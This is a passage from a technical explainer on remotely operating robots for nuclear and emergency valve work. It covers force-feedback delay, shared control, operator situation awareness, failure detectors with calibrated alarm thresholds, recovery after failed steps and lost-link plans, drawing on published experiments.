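A force-reflecting handle lets an operator turning a stiff valve feel how hard the gripper is pushing. It pushes back on the operator's hand with the force measured at the gripper. Over a slow link, this push arrives late, which can make the handle vibrate with growing force.

Suppose the gripper presses a pipe of stiffness k to a depth x. Without delay, the operator feels a force kx. With a short round-trip delay τ, the force corresponds to the earlier depth, which is about x − vτ if the hand is moving inwards at speed v. The operator therefore feels

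F = k(x − vτ) = kx − kτv.

The first term is the ordinary resistance of the pipe. The second always pushes in the direction the hand is moving. It weakens the resistance on the way in and strengthens the push on the way out, so each cycle gives back more energy than the hand put in. Damping in the hand and handle, b, absorbs some of this energy. The vibration grows when kτ is greater than b.

With an illustrative stiffness k of 1,000 newtons per metre and damping b of 10 newton-seconds per metre, the longest safe delay is 10 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, the system has to reduce the stiffness the operator feels to about a tenth of the real value. Extra damping also helps, but makes the handle sluggish. Without either remedy, the handle vibrates and the gripper follows it, so in the corridor the gripper could hammer a corroded pipe.

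### Shared control and software guides

Letting the robot control the force is often a better solution. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) describes a spectrum from direct control to supervisory control. In shared control, which lies between them, the person and the software each control part of the same movement.

García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, tested remote control of a robot arm on a swabbing task like those in nuclear maintenance. Twenty people in Bristol steered an arm in Genoa across a flat surface, while a controller in Genoa aimed to hold the contact force at 5 newtons. Only the steering commands crossed the link, so its round-trip delay of less than 100 milliseconds could not destabilise the force control. When the arm first touched the surface, it increased its force from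 1 to 10 newtons over one second and used the measurements to estimate the surface's stiffness. Before using this method on a corroded pipe, an engineer would have to check that the pipe could withstand that force.

The experiment compared a joystick with a touchscreen on which the arm followed the operator's finger. The median completion time was 5.38 minutes with the joystick and 2.50 with the touchscreen. On a curved path, the touchscreen raised coverage of the target area from 84.1% to 90.7%. It also reduced workload from 52 to 43 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100. García Cárdenas and colleagues credit the automatic force control with easing the operator's work, but they describe no condition in which operators controlled the force themselves, so the results are better evidence for the touchscreen than for shared control.

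In a third condition, the operator clicked once and the arm played back the whole movement, and workload fell to 31. García Cárdenas and colleagues do not propose this for real decontamination, because playback works only when the task is fully known and does not change.

Virtual fixtures are software guides that resist wrong movements, much as a ruler guides a pencil. One kind divides the operator's commanded velocity into a part along the desired path and a part across it, then sends the arm

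v = v_along + c · v_across,

where c lies between 0 and 1. If c is 1, there is no guidance, and if it is 0, the arm cannot leave the path. Another kind keeps the arm out of a forbidden region. The Genoa arm had a software boundary of this sort, and it ignored finger positions too far from its own, so a sudden jump of the finger could not make the arm lurch.

For the corridor valve, a fixture could help by keeping the gripper on a circle around the valve's stem, provided the software had located the stem correctly. If its estimate were 3 centimetres out, the fixture would make the gripper push sideways on the stem and would resist the operator's corrections. Operators therefore need a way to switch the fixture off, and a separate force limit that stays on when they do.

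### Losing track of an automated task

These aids all take work away from the operator, which risks reducing the operator's situation awareness. Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and people acquire much of it by doing the task. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when a program does the task for them.

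Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and compared five arrangements from manual work to full automation. When the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves, and those with low situation awareness took longer. The loss of situation awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris attribute it mainly to the change from actively working out a decision to passively watching one being made.

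In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 experiments. More automation clearly improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also worsened situation awareness, and people performed worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from helping people interpret information to selecting actions. In the corridor, that is roughly the difference between software that outlines every valve in the camera picture and software that picks the valve to turn.

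Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails and how much each failure costs. Suppose automation saves g seconds when it works and costs l extra seconds when it fails, both compared with manual work. It saves time on average if its failure probability is below

g / (g + l).

If autonomy saves 40 seconds and a failure loses ten minutes, the threshold failure rate is about 6%. If a failure leaves the robot blocking the only corridor, the time lost, l, is much larger and the threshold is close to zero. An operator who has stopped paying attention also increases l. The vision-language-action models in the first section failed far more often than 6% under disturbance, although those were simulated tabletop tasks.

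### When both the robot and the operator can take control

One possible answer is to change the division of work during the task. Bruemmer, Dudenhoeffer and Marble, in *Dynamic-Autonomy for Urban Search and Rescue*, describe a wheeled robot that Idaho's national laboratory took to a competition in 2002. It had four control modes, and the laboratory later added a fifth, collaborative tasking:

| Mode | Sets the goal | Chooses the direction | Drives | Prevents collisions |
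|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Safe | Operator | Operator | Operator | Robot |
| Shared | Operator | Operator | Robot | Robot |
| Collaborative tasking | Operator | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Autonomous | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

In safe mode, the robot's software acts as a safety filter on the person's commands, refusing dangerous ones and stopping the robot just before a collision. The robot also had sensors pointing down at the floor ahead so that it would not drive off the top of a staircase. Its best competition runs were mostly in shared mode. This was a demonstration without a controlled comparison, but operators found it hard to remember where the robot was when it had no working map.

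The laboratory's later experiments did compare modes. In *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues describe an early one in which some operators understood and trusted the robot's behaviour and did much better than with teleoperation. Others found its initiative confusing and did worse. When operators could not predict the robot, they tried to prevent or counter its actions, which the researchers call a "fight for control". The two groups emerged during the experiment, so more capable operators may simply have been quicker both to trust the robot and to use it well.

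The next experiment aimed to prevent operators and the robot from competing for control. Operators several storeys away guided a robot around an arena about 15 metres square and identified objects such as a skull and a brass lamp while answering arithmetic questions. One group used shared mode and could override the robot at any time. The other used collaborative tasking, in which operators set targets on a map and the joystick stayed off until the robot had finished each step.

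Completion times did not differ significantly, but the collaborative group answered the arithmetic questions in an average of 25.1 seconds and got 89.2% right, compared with 49.2 seconds and 72.4% for the shared group. This suggests that driving took less of the collaborative group's attention. Its members also felt more in control, although they had less opportunity to steer.

Bruemmer and colleagues also report 27 instances of confusion in the collaborative group and 59 in the shared group. They counted one each time the joystick vibrated because an operator had asked for an impossible movement. This measure favours collaborative tasking because operators cannot make joystick errors while the joystick is off, so the arithmetic results are more convincing.

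The same researchers tested a mine-clearing robot under similar high-level control, without video or a joystick. In 26 runs along a 50-metre lane, it found 130 of 135 buried mines and took an average of 5.75 minutes. The army estimated that a trained soldier would take about 25 minutes and find 80% of the mines. This comparison is rough because soldiers did not work the same lane in the experiment. Searching a prepared lane for a known target is also easier to specify in advance than searching for a valve among damaged pipes.

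Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, studied switching between teleoperation and automatic navigation. In some runs only the operator could switch modes, while in others software could also switch them if the robot's progress towards its goal was too slow compared with the speed a path planner suggested. Operators also had a second task. In simulation they compared rotated shapes, and with the real robot they marked victims and hazards on a floor plan.

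| Experiment | Who could change the mode | Mean driving time | Workload | Mode changes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Software | 392.3 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulation, 16 people | Both | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody (teleoperation only) | 366.3 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real robot, 12 people | Operator | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
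| Real robot, 12 people | Both | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In simulation, letting the software share in decisions appeared to save about 44 seconds. However, the operator-only figures came from the same people seven months earlier, so practice may account for some of the difference. The experiment with the real robot rotated the order of the modes to avoid this practice effect. It took place in a corridor and two offices, with an unmapped box narrowing one entrance, shiny surfaces that interfered with the laser scanner, and a weak wireless signal in one room.

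Letting operators switch modes there reduced the driving time by 38 seconds, or about 10%, compared with teleoperation. When the software could switch too, the time did not differ significantly from teleoperation or from operator-only switching. Operators sometimes drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software treated this detour as poor progress and switched to automatic navigation, and the operator switched back. In the reactor corridor, the same rule could make the robot walk away while its operator is examining a crack in a pipe.

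Runs with more software-initiated switches took longer. Chiou and colleagues suggest that either the conflict slowed operators down or the software intervened more for those who were already struggling, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Chiou's earlier thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control* (2017), also describes an operator who switched 37 times in one run, briefly taking over wherever he thought the robot was cornering badly. Other operators switched much less, so a rule that suits one person may irritate another.

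Software that recognised the operator's intention might avoid some of these conflicts. *Probabilistic Human Intent Prediction for Mobile Manipulation* (Contreras, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that infers where an operator is heading from the robot's motion and a map, then infers the intended object from camera images, the gripper's movement and what the gripper can grasp. Five people each completed five simulated tasks. In tasks where the gripper's shape ruled out some objects, the program made a confident prediction with a median of 23.6 seconds remaining, compared with 7.8 seconds for an existing method. The researchers ran the program on recordings afterwards, so the operators never used a robot that acted on its predictions. If a robot acted on a wrong prediction during a real task, it could cause the same conflict over control.

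### Several operators and the ground ahead

A reactor mission may need more than one robot. The corridor robot could carry the arm while a drone provides another view, as the fire brigade tried to do at the chemical plant. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) tested how two operators should share information. They based their display on requirements from people in the nuclear sector, who wanted information that the whole team could see, status reports specific to each job, and more than one camera view.

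Eight pairs of volunteers used a simulation of the Zwentendorf nuclear plant in Austria. One person flew a drone to find a radiation source and the other drove a ground robot to turn it off at a valve. The pair then retrieved a rescue dummy. Each pair worked in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Mission time | Collisions | Awareness questions correct | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared display | 292.8 s | 0.9 | 91.1% | 38.2 |
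| Separate rooms, shared display | 351.6 s | 3.0 | 80.0% | 57.7 |
| Same room, separate displays | 385.1 s | 3.3 | 69.3% | 42.0 |

The researchers measured awareness by asking questions while the simulation was frozen. Sitting together reduced workload, and sharing a display improved awareness. Pairs who did both also talked less, probably because they had less to explain to each other. They used 158 words per run, compared with 250 for pairs in separate rooms and 299 for pairs with separate displays.

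This result supports seating an emergency team's operators together and showing them the same pictures, which is a simple precaution. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because one click turned the valve or gripped the dummy once the arm was close enough. The participants were students, and Kenan and colleagues plan further tests with experts and real robots.

Operators and robots can also disagree about whether terrain is passable. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys aids that estimate whether a robot can cross a piece of terrain. The operator judges the ground from a delayed, incomplete picture, while the robot uses its own sensors. The operator may refuse a safe route because it looks bad, or override a justified warning.

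One of their proposed measures compares the points at which each side considers the ground too risky. If the operator's threshold is τ_h, the robot's is τ_r and Δτ is the range of possible thresholds, agreement is

max(0, 1 − |τ_h − τ_r| / Δτ).

For example, if the operator accepts slopes up to 15 degrees and the robot accepts slopes up to 25, they differ by 10 degrees. If the range is 20 degrees, agreement is 0.5. A low score could prompt the software to show why it considers a slope safe. But a high score only means that the operator and the robot agree, and both could be wrong about a wet floor. The measure comes from a survey, with no experiment showing that it prevents falls, so a team should not use it to relax a speed limit.

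### How much to leave to the operator

Many emergency teams prefer to have a person control every motion, because a team that steers the robot throughout knows what the robot has just done and what the ground was like. Bruemmer and colleagues observe that practitioners would rather use an inefficient tool they understand than an efficient one they do not fully trust. According to Chiou and colleagues, crews at Fukushima Daiichi used pure teleoperation for this reason, even though their robots had autonomous functions. The team at the chemical plant also used teleoperation and succeeded in turning its valve.

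The opposing view is that people should set goals and handle exceptions. In its favour, teleoperation was the slowest and most tiring mode in the real-robot experiment. Teleoperation also needs a continuous link, and people make mistakes under pressure, as they did with the search robots at the World Trade Center in 2001 and at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a later disaster-response competition. However, an exception may reach the operator when their awareness is lowest, and this approach relies on the robot to recognise the exception or ask for help.

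The experiments are poorly suited to settling this dispute. In the studies by Chiou, Kenan and García Cárdenas and their colleagues, runs averaged less than seven minutes, and most participants were students or other non-professionals. At Fukushima, plant workers with brief training operated robots for many hours while wearing protective suits and hearing radiation alarms. Busy operators have little time to become inattentive in a short trial, so the experiments probably understate the drawbacks of automation. One of Chiou's participants said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". That attitude helped with the second task, but it would be dangerous if the robot were heading for a hole.

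Short trials may also understate the drawbacks of teleoperation, since operators tire over a shift. Small samples reveal little about rare disasters. Chiou's real-robot experiment averaged 0.25 collisions per run under teleoperation and 0.08 in each other mode, which is three collisions in 12 runs compared with one. Even if a control mode lost no robots in 12 runs, its true loss rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The robots in these experiments mostly followed conventional planners or programmed behaviours. A learned controller may be harder for an operator to predict, which would make conflict over control more likely.

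These results are another reason to decide in advance who controls each step. The corridor robot should keep its own balance and stop for obstacles. The operator should choose the route at each junction, which also keeps them involved, and confirm the valve before the robot touches it. During the turn, the robot can limit the force while the operator controls the movement. Control should otherwise pass between them only at hold points, so that neither takes over in the middle of the other's manoeuvre. The operator should still be able to send a stop command at any time, but it will not arrive if the link is down, so the robot also needs a way to detect its own failures.

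## Experiments on staged tasks, failure detection and recovery

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something sensible to do next. In a staged task, the team settles this beforehand. If a step's end check fails, the robot can retry the step, retreat to where the previous one ended, or stop at a hold point. For the corridor robot, the plan might look like this:

| Step | Entry condition | Permitted actions | End check | If the check fails |
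|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the valve | Battery covers the return | Slow walking | Robot stands firmly within reach | Retreat to the last firm floor |
| Identify the valve | Robot still, camera clear | Moving the camera | Operator confirms the valve (hold point) | Look from another angle |
| Grip the handwheel | Operator's confirmation | Arm movement under a force limit | A gentle tug meets resistance | Open the gripper, withdraw, retry once |
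| Turn the valve | Secure grip, working link | Turning up to a torque limit | Wheel angle and a change in flow | Stop turning and ask the operator |
| Release the handwheel | Turning finished or abandoned | Opening the gripper, withdrawing the arm | Arm moves freely | Hold still and ask the operator |
| Walk back | Arm folded | Slow walking on ground already crossed | Robot at the exit | Retry from the last firm floor |

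Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, built a similar sequence for tightening a bolt that clamps two pipes together. The robot arm approaches the bolt, locates it, fits the tool over it, tightens it, turns back slightly to free the tool, and withdraws. Software carries out each step, and the operator then decides whether to approve the result, repeat the step or take over by hand. After a fault, the system can return to its last safe state.

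The end checks are limited by the instruments they use. Pagliara and colleagues relied on the measured torque and the operator's view through a camera, and they acknowledge that a joint could pass both checks and still fail the plant's acceptance tests. At the corridor valve, the wheel might turn by the required angle because its stem has sheared, so the table also lists a change in flow as a check.

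A person can miss a fault at a hold point too. In one test, the researchers shifted the bolt's estimated position by 4.3 centimetres and assumed the operator had approved it. The operator noticed the error only when the arm was already moving towards the wrong place, then stopped the arm and fitted the tool by hand. It therefore helps to begin the step after a hold point with slow, reversible movement.

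### Sequencing learned skills

Software must also decide which learned skill runs at each moment. A state machine lists the steps and the transitions allowed between them, such as "from gripping to turning, if the grip is secure". A behaviour tree arranges the skills as branches under nodes that control their order. A sequence node runs its branches one after another and stops at the first failure, while a fallback node tries each branch until one succeeds. A fallback node for the corridor robot's grip could try gripping from the front, then stepping sideways and gripping from there, then asking the operator.

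In both designs, the learned controller produces the movements within a step, and ordinary code that engineers can read and test decides which step comes next. That code needs a signal showing whether the last skill succeeded. A learned controller usually outputs only actions, so that signal has to come from elsewhere.

### What a retry is worth

If the walks in and out each have three stretches, the corridor plan has ten steps. If each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Allowing one independent retry per step reduces each step's failure rate from 5% to 0.25% and raises the chance of completing all ten to 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%.

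*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) uses the same 5% figures to argue that designers concentrate too much on getting the first attempt right. Its example is the nuclear glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which people, and now robot arms, sort radioactive waste. Nobody knows exactly what a waste canister contains until someone opens it, so some errors are unavoidable. This is a position paper with no experiment, and it presents the calculation as a simplification.

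The 97.5% figure assumes that somebody or something notices every failure, that the robot can always return to where the step began, and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Let d be the probability of noticing a failure, r the probability that the robot can undo it, and q the probability that the second attempt then succeeds. If the first attempt succeeds with probability p, the step succeeds overall with probability

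p + (1 − p) · d · r · q.

If, for illustration, d is 80%, r is 70% and q is 60%, retrying raises a step's success rate only from 95% to 96.7%. Ten such steps in a row all succeed 71% of the time, so most of the benefit of retrying is lost.

### Signals that a learned controller is failing

A typical failure detector converts a short history of sensor readings and actions into a score that rises as the run departs from normal successful ones, as *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a detector should raise few alarms during successful runs and raise alarms early during failed ones. Lowering the threshold leads to earlier alarms in failed runs but more false alarms in successful ones.

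One signal is inconsistency. Many controllers trained by imitation plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive plans overlap in time. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap in a detector called Sentinel. The plans have a random element, so Sentinel samples a batch of them each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old and new batches where they overlap. It adds these distances as the run continues,

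η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …,

and raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold. Because it uses a sum, the detector can catch a mild wobble that lasts for the whole run as well as a few large changes of plan.

A controller can fail even when its plans are consistent, for instance by steadily turning the wrong handwheel. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, to check from video whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans alone detected 44% of them, while using both methods detected 93%.

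The researchers then tested Sentinel on a real robot that had to push a chair, using ten successful runs and ten failed ones:

| Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Ten detections out of ten are still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The online vision-language model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which may be acceptable for a robot that has only stalled. The corridor robot would also lose this half of the detector whenever its radio link dropped, unless the model ran on board.

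*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two signals to detect failures, and needs little extra computation. One signal works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar conditions. The other tends to work better when the controller retries the same action endlessly, which would be dangerous at a corroded valve. Neither signal was reliable across tasks by itself.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that detects failures from the internal activity of a vision-language-action model. It is trained on successful and failed runs of many tasks, so engineers do not need a new detector for each one. On simulated tasks outside its training data, it scored failed runs higher than successful ones about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures based on the model's uncertainty about its own output reached only 54% to 62% on the models that allowed the comparison, so a controller's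 apparent confidence is a poor guide to whether it is succeeding.

In some runs, the *SAFE* detector may have warned of a failure before people judged that it had happened. In two examples on a real arm, though, the alarm came after the controller had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper. The tests covered only manipulation, so they provide little evidence about whether the detector could warn that a legged robot is about to fall.

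A detector that predicts the result of an action could give earlier warning. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) train one program to recognise failure in camera images and another to forecast the result of a proposed action. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning in simulation and on real robots. Such a forecast would be most valuable just before the arm applies torque to the valve.

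### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold with a known limit on false alarms. In its simplest form, engineers collect n successful runs and record the highest score in each. They then use the largest of these n values as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most

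1 / (n + 1).

Nineteen successful runs are enough to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. Agia and colleagues had ten such runs for the chair task, so the lowest limit they could set was about 9%. More elaborate versions of the method vary the threshold during the run, because a score that is normal while the arm reaches for a handwheel may be suspicious once the arm should be still.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector could satisfy it by never raising an alarm. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee about missed failures would also require recordings of failures. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps in a mission. If each of ten steps has a 5% chance of one, about 40% of otherwise faultless missions will include at least one.

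### False alarms in unfamiliar places

Calibration is reliable only if the mission resembles the calibration runs, but an emergency team has no successful runs from the corridor. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the two differ. Its detectors are trained only on successful runs, since nobody can list every way a task might go wrong. The most consistent detector is trained to recognize which camera images and robot positions are typical of success, and its score rises when the robot encounters something improbable.

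A two-armed robot had to fold a towel and clean up a spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone, was about 74% on these tasks, even counting only the best detector in each setting. The researchers also changed the starting conditions. One test used a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, and another used a green towel, although training had included only white and grey ones. Most detectors got worse when they kept their thresholds from the original conditions, and at times they flagged nearly every successful run as a failure.

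Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved a warning. This is a fair defence of the detector, but the corridor robot would still call for help almost constantly. Thresholds based on successful runs under the new conditions worked better. A team could approximate those conditions by rehearsing on a similar valve, as the team at the chemical plant did, and adding dust, poor lighting and a delayed link. The thresholds would then be calibrated for the rehearsal, and their relevance to the corridor would depend on how well the team had guessed the conditions there.

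A failure detector's false alarm rate also depends on the signal it monitors. In a simulated task, Agia and colleagues changed the size and shape of a box that two robots had to close, and the controller succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked flagged all of those successes as failures, while Sentinel's comparison of plans flagged about 7% of them. In places that will look unfamiliar, it seems better to monitor what the robot is doing than how unfamiliar the scene looks.

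*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) proposes using one program to detect anything unusual and a vision-language model to then filter out changes that do not threaten the task. This could keep a robot from stopping for every fallen ceiling tile, provided the model could tell a harmless tile from one that blocked the way out.

### Alarms that come too late

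In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined whether acting on an alarm would have helped. They saved the complete state of a simulator every few steps, then returned to each saved state and tried different responses, running 128,340 continuations in all. They counted a state as recoverable if a deliberately cautious estimate put the success rate of at least one response at 50% or higher.

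Of 66 failed runs of one vision-language-action model under disturbance, only 14 contained a state from which the model could recover by carrying on. A fixed recovery script has the arm pause, lower and open the gripper if necessary, back away, and then hand control back to the model. With this script also available, 34 runs contained a recoverable state. The other 32 had no recoverable state at any saved point.

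In runs that the script could rescue, the last recoverable state usually came early, at a median of step 64 out of 220. A simple detector that flagged when the arm had stopped moving caught 88% of failures, but its average alarm came at step 133. The script could also do harm, reducing the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 50 to 43 and from 51 to 41 on two deliberately weakened versions of the model.

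Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a detector can afford. In simplified form, with p as the failure rate and d as the share of failures detected, acting on alarms is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate is below

(p / (1 − p)) · d · S / C,

where S is the cost that a correct alarm saves and C is the cost of a false one. In their main calculation an alarm stopped the attempt and reset the task, and each reset cost as much as ten typical successful runs. A correct alarm saved only the remaining time of a doomed attempt. Even a perfect, instantaneous detector could therefore afford false alarms in only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. The detector that watched for a motionless arm had a rate of about 7%. On the two unweakened models, no detector demonstrably did better than ignoring alarms altogether, although some did on a weakened model that failed more often.

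False alarms and failures have different consequences in the corridor. Suppose 5% of steps fail, the detector catches 80% of these failures, a false alarm takes two minutes of the operator's time and a caught failure saves ten. The limit on the false-alarm rate is then about 21%. If a correct alarm saves the robot, the formula gives an even higher limit, but it leaves out how operators react. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that people start to ignore automated reports when too many of them are false.

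*RESCUE* also casts doubt on some published detection scores. Every failed run in its data lasted until the time limit, so a program that only measured elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly. When only the early part of each run was counted, the score of the detector that watched for a motionless arm fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. All of this took place in simulation; on hardware, some of the 34 recoverable runs might have ended with a damaged gripper.

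### Getting back to where a step began

Hold points should come just before irreversible actions, because a robot can reopen a gripper that has closed on empty air, but nobody can undo a burst pipe. The robot should do as much of the work as possible while it can still back out. For example, it should test its grip with a gentle tug before it applies any torque, while it can still let go.

Researchers have tried to train this kind of caution into controllers. Leave No Trace, a method from 2017, trains one program to do the task and another to return the robot to its starting state. The robot abandons an attempt if the second program estimates that it could not return the robot from where the first is heading. Recovery RL, from 2020, trains a separate recovery program and an estimate of each action's risk. The recovery program takes over when the estimated risk is too high. Recovery RL resembles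 the safety filters described earlier, but it lacks their proof of safety because its risk estimate is learned.

Later work on reset-free learning uses similar ideas to let robots practise for long periods with little human help, mainly to make training cheaper. To learn to return from awkward positions, a robot has to get into many of them, which is safe only where somebody can fetch it. The team would therefore need to finish this training before the mission.

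More recent methods add recovery to an existing controller. *Rewind-IL* (2026) keeps a library of checkpoints, intermediate states that its software has verified as safe. When successive plans no longer match, the robot returns to the latest checkpoint and replans. The method needs no further training, and its tests included long tasks on real robots. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mention two alternatives from the same year. AEGIS hands control to a stronger program, and B2FF steers the robot towards a familiar scene that it has generated in advance.

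Even after the arm returns to a checkpoint, the step's entry condition may no longer hold, for example because the robot has dropped a tool or bent the handwheel. The software should therefore check that condition again before each retry.

Limiting force during a failure can make the failure easier to reverse. Pagliara and colleagues made an arm push its tool against a misaligned bolt 40 times. In half the trials the arm followed its path rigidly, and in the other half it yielded to contact. Yielding reduced the average peak force from 163 newtons to 50 newtons. All 20 rigid trials triggered a safety stop that somebody had to reset manually, and none of the yielding trials did. In a corridor without a remote reset, each of those stops could have ended a mission.

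Legged robots also need to recover from falls. In 2019, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, could get up using a controller trained in simulation. Getting up requires space to roll and something firm to push against. A robot wedged between pipes may have neither, and one that carries an arm could damage it by rolling over. A sensible recovery procedure would use the cameras and joint sensors to check for space, fold the arm if it still moves, and then make one attempt with limited force.

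### Failures that repeat

Retrying a step helps little if the cause of the failure is still there. Suppose half of each step's 5% failure rate comes from chance and half from a persistent cause, such as a seized valve or a dirty lens. Allowing one retry per step then raises the probability of completing ten steps from 60% to about 77%. Unlimited retries raise it only to 78%, because they don't remove the persistent causes.

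The response to a failure should depend on its cause. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin give the example of an arm that drifts out of position. If the cause is noise in a sensor or motor, a small correction may be enough, but a failed motor needs repair or replacement. In a glovebox with clouded windows, another attempt from the same viewpoint will probably fail, while a view from a clearer angle might work. The corridor robot could retry once in the same way, retry once with something changed, and then stop at a hold point.

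Pagliara and colleagues describe an existing automated bolting system that recognises five kinds of failure but retries by itself only after a timeout. For the other four, it calls for human help but gives the operator no means of recovery. Their own system lets the operator take over through a handle with force feedback. When they simulated a broken bolt driver, an experienced operator tightened the bolt manually in 19 of 20 trials and needed 3 to 10 seconds to take control.

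The 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%, and it applies to one trained operator. In the single failed trial, the arm collided with itself, and the operator did not notice even though the display showed the arm's full posture. Recovery by a human operator therefore needs limits too, including a program that blocks self-collisions while the operator is in control.

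The robot also needs a rule for when to ask for help. KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues summarised by Xu and colleagues, applies conformal calibration to a language model that chooses the robot's next action. It produces a set of plausible actions and has the robot ask a person when the set is ambiguous. If the operator says "close the valve" and the camera shows two handwheels, the set might include turning either one, so the robot would ask which to turn. As with failure detectors, the calibration is reliable only if the new situation resembles those used for calibration. The set would not include turning a valve hidden behind a pipe.

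*Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* (Hoque, 2024) develops methods that let robots request help, so that supervisors do not have to watch them constantly. Interactive fleet learning extends this to many robots with a few supervisors, and trains the robots further on the supervisors' corrections. The experiments included fleets of more than 100 simulated robots and four physical ones. This approach could help a site that runs many similar inspections.

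Saving the operator's attention is less attractive with a single robot in the corridor, because the experiments on operators suggest that someone who has stopped paying attention will be slower to take over when the robot requests help. Retraining during the mission is also a problem, because the detector's threshold was set using runs of the old controller and may not suit the new one. It is probably better to save the corrections and retrain after the robot has come out.

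### When the link is down

A robot that loses its link must decide without human help whether to wait, retrace its path or finish the current step. The best choice depends on what it was doing when the link dropped. Pagliara and colleagues' arm keeps following the last command it received. This is fairly safe if the command is a position and the arm yields to contact, since the arm goes there and holds still. It would be dangerous for a legged robot whose last command was a speed, because the robot would keep walking. The bolting experiments ran over a fast local network, so they did not test an outage.

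Each step in the plan should therefore include its own lost-link response:

| When the link drops | First response | If the link stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Walking in | Finish the footstep and stand on firm floor | Retrace the path to the last point with contact |
| Looking for the valve | Keep the camera images and stand still | Retrace the path |
| Gripping | Open the gripper and withdraw the arm | Fold the arm and retrace the path |
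| Turning the valve | Stop turning and remove the torque | Follow the plant engineers' instruction for a partly turned valve |
| Walking back | Continue | Continue to the exit |

Retracing its path is often a good way for a robot to restore the link. Under the 15-metre limit from the first section, a robot walking at half a metre a second could return to its last point of radio contact within 30 seconds. Retracing will not help if the fault is in the operators' equipment or if fallen debris has blocked the path.

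Losing the link is hardest to plan for during the turning step. A half-closed valve may be worse than either an open or a closed one, in which case finishing the turn could be safest. In other plants, an unsupervised turn could break the pipe. The people who know the plant have to choose before the robot enters, and it can then act on that choice without a link.

Waiting also needs a time limit. Suppose the robot has enough battery for another 40 minutes, needs 15 to walk out and must keep 10 in reserve. If standing uses power as quickly as walking, it can wait for 15 minutes. Suppose its electronics can also absorb another 20 grays of radiation and will absorb 5 on the walk out. If the dose rate where it stands is 40 grays an hour, it can wait for 15/40 of an hour, or 22.5 minutes. The battery limit is shorter, so the robot should leave after 15 minutes, and sooner if its gauges or dose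 estimates are uncertain. In a rehearsal, the team can test all of this by switching off the radio during each step.

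## Formal checks, simulation and test counts before a robot goes in

Switching off the radio in a rehearsal tests the lost-link plan only in the situations the team thinks to stage. On the real mission, the link might drop just after radiation has risen behind the robot. Model checking can find such combinations before entry by using a program to search every sequence of events that a written model of the robot and its surroundings allows.

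### Searching every path through the rules

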